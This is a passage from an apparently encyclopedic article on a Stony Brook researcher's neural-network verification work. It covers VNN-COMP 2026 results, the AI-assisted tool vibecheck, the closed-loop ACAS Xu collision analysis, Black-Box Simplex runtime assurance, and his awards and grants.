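| nnenum | 6 (740.3) | 11 (489.3) | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 7 (593.3) | 12 (450.8) | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | – | 13 (0) | 254 | 955 |

nnenum fell from sixth place to eleventh. New entrants account for some of this, but its share of the maximum score also fell, from 46% to 20%. It competed on only 13 of the 24 benchmarks and scored nothing on the rest. It had given no wrong answers in 2025, and the 58 in 2026 cost it 8,700 points before rescaling, compared with 13,780 points for the problems it solved.

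α,β-CROWN also had the highest score in 2021, according to an award notice from VNN-COMP (2021). The 2025 and 2026 reports, both of which Bak co-wrote, conclude that the best tools now combine linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. Branch and bound means computing bounds on the output and splitting the problem wherever they are too loose. nnenum does this too, so the main difference lies in how the tools compute the bounds.

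nnenum runs on ordinary processors and relies heavily on linear programs. α,β-CROWN encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines and carries the resulting formulas through the network. The slope of the lower line can be anything from 0 to 1, and the tool adjusts these slopes to tighten the final bound. It also builds the limits created by each split into the same calculation. Most of this is matrix arithmetic, which a GPU can do for many pieces at once. α,β-CROWN also supports transformers and many functions other than ReLU, so it can compete on more benchmarks. Bak's group has added a simple form of bound propagation to nnenum, but the 2026 version still ran without a GPU.

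### Vibecheck

Bak's other 2026 entry, vibecheck, came within 66 points of first place. He and Doug Wehbe built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote the code from their instructions. Vibecheck combines star sets, zonotopes and slope adjustment like that of α,β-CROWN with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that they call "maybe new".

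Vibecheck solved 56 fewer problems than α,β-CROWN and gave no wrong answers. It also came second in the extended track, with 574 points out of 600. Two people working with an AI model had nearly matched a tool that several research groups had developed over years. They could draw on the winning methods, which were already public. Versions of 23 of the 24 regular benchmarks had also appeared in 2025, so the developers had plenty of material for testing.

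### Criticism of the benchmarks

Some of the criticism comes from entrants. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, who proposed the Relusplitter benchmark, argue that many existing problems fail to distinguish modern tools because they are too easy or too hard, and that the networks lack variety. Relusplitter rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more undecided ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to verify.

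Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered SuperSimple partly to measure how easy the problems were. The tool searches for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation, and gives up if neither works. It never splits a ReLU, yet it solved 46% of the regular problems in 2026. It found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so proofs separate strong tools from weak ones much better than violations do.

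Kaulen also proposed harder problems based on six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. α,β-CROWN had timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 checks on these classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check. The new benchmark contains 60 of the checks, 18 of which had timed out.

Reusing benchmarks lets teams tune their tools to familiar networks. The organisers ask benchmark proposers to generate problems from a random seed, which can vary the inputs but leaves the networks the same. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future editions reduce tuning and include benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year. Without such benchmarks, a tool's scores in different years are hard to compare because they depend on the selection of problems and the other entrants.

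Another concern is that the networks in the competition differ from the systems people use. Cordeiro (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, distinguishes a network's original implementation from the verifier-friendly version that tools analyse. An object-detection benchmark, for example, uses a much smaller network in place of most of the original. A power-grid benchmark has trigonometric formulas built into the network because VNN-LIB could not express them. Bak and Ali Arjomandbigdeli had to add a connection to an aircraft-taxiing network so that a property could refer to both the network's inputs and outputs.

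The competition has since adopted a more expressive format, VNN-LIB 2.0, which Matthew Daggitt announced on the field's mailing list, vnn-list, in December 2025. It has a formal grammar and can describe nonlinear properties and properties that involve several networks. Every regular benchmark in 2026 had a version in the new format, and four extended benchmarks used only that format. Ladner and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers want to verify more complex properties, and they plan to move fully to the new format in 2027. The new format does not address simplifications made because the original network was too large to verify.

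### Can the answers be trusted?

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved really holds. The competition has no answer key for most problems, so a false proof is usually caught only if another tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks help by including problems whose answers are known in advance. SoundnessBench contains problems with counterexamples that its designers hid from standard search methods. SAT ReLU encodes 100 logic puzzles as networks, half with solutions and half without.

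In 2025 the organisers found that, because of rounding errors, the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They therefore scored the tools twice, first accepting only counterexamples that violated the property exactly, and then allowing an error of one millionth. The second rule admitted more counterexamples, which contradicted more of the tools' claimed proofs. The number of wrong answers rose from 2 to 20 for CORA, from 0 to 19 for NNV, and from 55 to 437 for SobolBox. SobolBox infers safety from sampling, and its author calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". α,β-CROWN won under both rules, and nnenum overtook NNV for fifth place under the second.

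Allowing an error creates its own difficulty. One tool may correctly prove the exact property while another finds a counterexample to the slightly looser version. The 2026 rules deal with this as follows:

- The input of a counterexample must meet the specification exactly.
- The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of the same software. If the output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns full points and counts against any tool that claimed a proof.
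- If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points but does not count against other tools.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scoring reproducible but does not settle borderline cases. The reference software also rounds its results, while many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, as HyLAA did. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) instead verify the floating-point program that implements the network.

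Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a claimed proof is much harder to check. Vibecheck reported 1,947 proofs in the 2026 regular track, and no valid counterexample to any of them was found during scoring. This is good evidence that they are correct, but a false proof could survive if no tool found the counterexample. In the longer term, the organisers want to require tools to output their proofs so that a separate program can check them. Errors in a verifier's code, whether a person or an AI model wrote the code, would then matter much less.

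## Stony Brook faculty work, research group and awards, 2020 to 2026

Bak joined Stony Brook's Department of Computer Science as an assistant professor in autumn 2020. The department's directory listed him as an associate professor in September 2026, although an older university profile still lists him as an assistant professor. The university's pages do not date the promotion, but it probably came between June 2024, when he won an award for assistant professors, and April 2026, when his department page showed the new rank.

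Much of his research since 2020 concerns machines that a neural network steers. For these, the open-loop checks used in VNN-COMP are not enough.

### Why checking single outputs is not enough

Suppose a network controls the vehicle from the earlier Simplex example, which can brake at 5 m/s². An open-loop check might confirm that the network commands full braking whenever a wall is less than 30 m away. The network could pass this check for every possible input and the vehicle could still crash, because at 20 m/s it needs 40 m to stop. If it starts braking at 30 m, it hits the wall at 10 m/s. Closed-loop verification would catch this because it analyzes the network and the vehicle together over time.

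ACAS Xu has the same gap. It advises an uncrewed aircraft (the "ownship") on how to avoid another (the "intruder"). Its designers stored this advice in 2 gigabytes of look-up tables, which other researchers compressed into the 45 networks, about 5 megabytes in total. Once a second, one network outputs no turn, a weak turn of 1.5° per second or a strong turn of 3° per second, with both turns available to either side. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs. Each turn changes the next network's input, so a minute of advice that looks reasonable at every step can still lead to a collision.

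Bak had already worked on this problem with Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and others. *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* considered only a few hundred feet of uncertainty in position around particular test cases. The full problem includes every direction of approach and a wide range of speeds for both aircraft.

### Searching backwards from collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the whole system safe. They started from the collisions and worked backwards:

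1. Divide all collision states into small cells. A collision here means that the aircraft are within 500 ft of each other horizontally and have no vertical separation.
2. For each cell, compute where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. For a given turn rate the motion is linear and reversible, so this calculation is exact.
3. Cover those earlier states with a grid and run the networks at each grid point. Keep only the states in which the network would really have given the advice that leads to the collision.
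4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter can end in that cell. If the search gets back to a separation of more than 60,760 ft, where the networks are not yet active, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

Because the states are rounded to a grid, the program only has to run the networks, which is much easier than verifying them and works for a network of any size or type. But any proof applies to a modified controller whose inputs are rounded. So when the search finds a collision, the program replays the encounter with the original networks. If the aircraft miss each other in the replay, the program halves one of the grid spacings and searches again.

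The first attempt used spacings of 500 ft for position, 100 ft/s for speed and 1.5° for heading. That gave 4 cells for position, 11 for the ownship's speed, 12 for the intruder's speed and 240 for heading. With five possible previous advisories and two cases for vertical motion, there were 1,267,200 cells to check. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Collisions also occurred with the original networks.

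Bak and Tran had made the problem easier for the networks than real flight would be. Sensors were perfect, the ownship followed advice instantly and exactly, and the intruder flew straight. They describe four collisions in detail (100 ft/s is about 59 knots):

| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | The ownship turned as soon as the intruder came into range, but was too slow to get clear |
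| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | The ownship was already clear of the intruder's path, and the advice turned it back into it |
| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | The networks kept advising a right turn in the last few seconds, when stopping the turn would probably have avoided the collision |
| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | The advice switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

The second case is the most worrying, since there would have been no collision without the system. Designers usually judge such systems by how much they reduce collisions over many simulated encounters, and a system can do well on that measure while causing some collisions.

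The fourth case probably stems from how the networks receive directions. An intruder directly behind the ownship can have a bearing of 180° or −180°, which are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. The advice switched when the bearing jumped from one to the other.

Random testing rarely finds these failures. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million random encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, about one collision occurred in every 14 batches. Nearly all the collisions involved a slow ownship and a very fast intruder. Across 150 million same-altitude encounters, no intruder slower than 928 ft/s caused a collision, whereas the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390 ft/s. The simulations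 sampled speeds and directions uniformly, so these rates do not estimate how often real aircraft would collide.

The method could also prove safety in narrower conditions. With the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, it checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no collisions. An engineer could make this proof apply to a real aircraft by building the rounding into the controller, which would probably reduce performance slightly. Bak and Tran suggest that this approach could help with certification.

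They also compared their method with earlier work on Horizontal CAS, a similar but simpler system. The earlier analysis took 227 processor-hours with both speeds fixed. Bak and Tran analysed the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same fixed speeds in 61 seconds, which is at most about 2.2 processor-hours on their server. However, the earlier method can account for sensor errors and pilot delay, which theirs leaves out.

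Bak and Tran titled their preprint "Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu is Unsafe", then added "Early Prototype" to the title of the conference version, which doesn't explain the change. The narrower title fits the evidence better because they tested one set of experimental networks, and the collisions they found don't show whether the look-up tables or later versions of ACAS Xu are safe.

### Benchmarks for the whole loop

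The 2022 study offered no proof, under any conditions, for the original networks without rounding. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) turned this open case into eight problems for other researchers' tools. The easiest vary only one quantity, such as the intruder's starting position. The hardest, T8, varies everything, and they thought it was beyond the tools of the time.

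They ran a million random simulations of each problem to see how close it was to the boundary between safe and unsafe. At equal altitude, T8 produced 8 collisions per million, close to the 2022 study's rate of about 11. The problem that varied only the two speeds produced nearly 6,000 per million, because its fixed values described a dangerous encounter.

These figures assume that the intruder flies straight. When it turned at a constant rate, T8 produced between 411 and 599 collisions per million, depending on the turn. If a faster intruder deliberately steers towards the ownship, no advice can guarantee safety, so a fair test must limit what the intruder can do. Sheikhi and Bak proposed variants with sensor noise, imprecise turns and delays of up to a quarter of a second. They also supplied a version in which both aircraft follow the F-16 model from Bak's Air Force years.

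### Controllers that use a camera

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Bak a five-year CAREER award to develop the rounding idea. In *CAREER*, Bak argues that a system that performs well 99.9% of the time may still be unacceptable if it controls a physical machine. The project therefore replaces an AI component with an approximation that performs about as well and is easier to verify.

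In the project poster *CAREER*, Bak (2024) limits the goal to networks with few inputs. The limit is needed because each added input multiplies the number of grid points. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, but a camera image has thousands. Even a 10 × 10 pixel image, with each pixel rounded to black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10³⁰.

Cameras also create a modelling problem, since no equation gives the images a camera might record from a particular position. Feiyang Cai, Chuchu Fan and Bak addressed both difficulties in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems Using Composition and Unrolling*, listed by dblp under the 2025 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. Like some earlier researchers, they trained a second neural network to generate an image from the machine's state. This network replaces the camera, so the whole loop again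 has only a few inputs.

Earlier analyses of such loops quickly became too pessimistic. In an invented example, an aircraft is taxiing up to 1 m to either side of the centre line, and at each step the controller moves it halfway back to the line. After one step, the true range is 0.5 m to either side. But suppose a tool works out the range of possible corrections, up to 0.5 m in either direction, and adds it to the range of positions. It gets 1.5 m, because it combines positions with corrections meant for other positions. After two steps, it gets 2.25 m, while the true range is 0.25 m.

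Cai, Fan and Bak avoid this by joining the generator, the controller and the equations of motion into one large network, which preserves the link between position and correction. They also chain copies of this network to analyse several steps at once, which stops errors from building up between steps. On an aircraft-taxiing system, the older method's final reachable set was 175% larger than theirs. On an emergency-braking system whose images had 24 times as many values, the older method could not prove any starting state safe, while theirs could prove some. These proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce, so rain on the lens, or anything else missing from the generator's training data, could still make the real system fail.

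### Black-Box Simplex

The Simplex architecture from Bak's doctoral work offers a way to use a network that nobody can verify, but it needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe in advance. There is no direct way to construct such a controller for nonlinear systems. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) removes the need to prove the backup safe in advance. Bak wrote the paper with Usama Mehmood, Sheikhi and two other Stony Brook professors, Scott Smolka and Scott Stoller.

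In their design, the backup controller supplies a complete plan at every step, and the decision module checks that particular plan. The module always keeps one plan that has already passed. At each step:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller writes a plan that begins with this command and then brings the machine to a state where it can stay safe forever.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored one. If not, or if the check takes too long, the module keeps the stored plan.
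4. The machine carries out the next command in the stored plan.

For example, the vehicle is at 57 m, moving at 20 m/s toward a wall at 100 m, when the main controller commands acceleration. The backup controller proposes 0.1 s of acceleration followed by full braking. The simulated vehicle stops at 99.8 m, so the module accepts the plan and the vehicle accelerates. At the next check, the main controller commands acceleration again, but the simulated vehicle would stop at 102.7 m. The module rejects the new plan and continues with the old one, whose next command is to brake.

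If a bug made the backup controller brake at half strength, its first plan would end at about 141 m, so the module would reject it and keep the plan it had already stored. A faulty backup controller can therefore make the vehicle stop early but cannot cause a crash.

Mehmood and colleagues prove safety by induction. The machine starts with a safe plan, and the module replaces it only with another safe plan, so the machine always has one to follow. Since a module that rejected everything would also be safe, they prove a second theorem. The main controller keeps control at every step if its commands always leave a safe plan available, the backup controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

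These guarantees require computing power while the machine operates. An ordinary Simplex module can compare the current state with a rule that engineers worked out beforehand, but this one has to simulate a whole plan at each step. If wind or other disturbances matter, it must compute a reachable set instead, which takes longer. A slow check never makes the machine unsafe, but it makes the main controller lose control more often. The module also needs an accurate model and, at the start, a safe plan.

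A plan for a fixed-wing aircraft cannot safely end with a stop, as a plan for a car can. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of aircraft could instead fly in non-intersecting circles until a person intervenes. In one case study, imperfect neural networks steer 15 simulated F-16s across a circle. Two of the aircraft collide when the networks fly alone. With Black-Box Simplex, all 15 cross while staying 1,500 ft apart, in a pattern that resembles a roundabout. The other case study uses robots whose controllers repeatedly solve an optimisation problem, which also makes them hard to verify in advance.

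The paper appeared at a NASA conference in 2022, and the same five authors published a journal article on groups of machines in 2025. The NSF repository's entry for *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture* (2022) has an abstract that probably describes the longer version. The abstract describes an added method for safely blending the two controllers' commands, so that a group loses less performance when the backup intervenes.

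### Testing with simulators

Bak has worked on better testing for systems that are available only as simulators, with no equations that a verification tool could analyse. One of his 2022 papers, written with Sheikhi, Edward Kim and Duggirala, presents a method for generating tests that reach new kinds of behaviour. Another describes a study that stress-tested overtaking by autonomous racing cars.

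Such methods usually look for violations of a stated property or try to cover as much of the system's behaviour as possible. In *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators* (2025), Semaan Douglas Wehbe and Bak look for rare behaviour that nobody thought to specify. They assume that the simulator reports which mode the system is in, such as "climb" or "level off", and record the order of the modes in each run. A rare order may indicate behaviour the designer did not expect.

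Random sampling is a slow way to find rare orders, since one that occurs once in every 100,000 runs takes 100,000 runs on average to appear. Wehbe and Bak developed two sampling algorithms that steer the search towards unusual orders, and in some of their benchmarks these were more than 100 times as fast as random sampling. An engineer still has to decide whether each rare run is a fault, and the search cannot rule out others.

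### Collaborators and research group

Stony Brook's faculty pages do not list the members of Bak's research group, and co-authorship does not show who was his student or employee. His most frequent co-authors in these years include Niklas Kochdumper. Dblp lists twelve publications they co-authored from 2020 to 2025, mostly about reachable sets. Bak also published repeatedly with Ertai Luo, Yushen Huang, Andrew Mata and Ali Arjomandbigdeli. Within the department, he has published with Smolka, Stoller, Steven Skiena, Yifan Sun and Amir Rahmati.

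His 2026 work includes the VNN-COMP report and vibecheck. In November, other researchers cited vibecheck in *Hyperlyve* (2026), a paper on proving that systems with ReLU networks are stable.

### Awards and grants

Bak won a Young Investigator award from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research in 2020. The programme supports basic research of military interest by scientists who finished their doctorates within the previous seven years. Robinson reports in *AFOSR awards grants to 36 scientists and engineers* that the programme chose 36 winners from more than 215 proposals and gave each $450,000 over three years. Bak's project was on fuzz testing for autonomous machines. Fuzz testing means running a system on many automatically generated inputs to provoke failures.

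Bak received an NSF CAREER award in 2023, which runs until July 2028. In 2024 he was one of five winners of the Stony Brook Foundation Trustees Faculty Award, which recognises promising researchers early in their careers. Stony Brook University (2024) reported that the $20,000 would pay for a one-year addition to the CAREER project to study sets known as constrained polynomial zonotopes.

An ordinary zonotope always has flat sides and no dents. A polynomial zonotope also allows its weights to be multiplied together, so it can describe curved shapes. For example, the points (a, a²) with a between −1 and 1 form part of a parabola. The smallest box around this curve also contains points off the curve, such as (0, 0.9), so a tool using the box might report a danger that does not exist. But checking whether a curved set touches an unsafe region is much harder than checking a box. Bak proposed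 to develop faster checks and ways to simplify the sets when they become too complicated.

The Office of Naval Research also funded Bak's work on verifying large autonomous systems from 2022 to 2025, and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded a one-year study with Rahmati of how sensor noise affects learned controllers. An Air Force Research Laboratory project on run-time assurance ended in May 2026. The newest grant listed by Stony Brook University runs from August 2025 to July 2028 and funds a project, led by Bak and Smolka, to mitigate errors in air traffic control.
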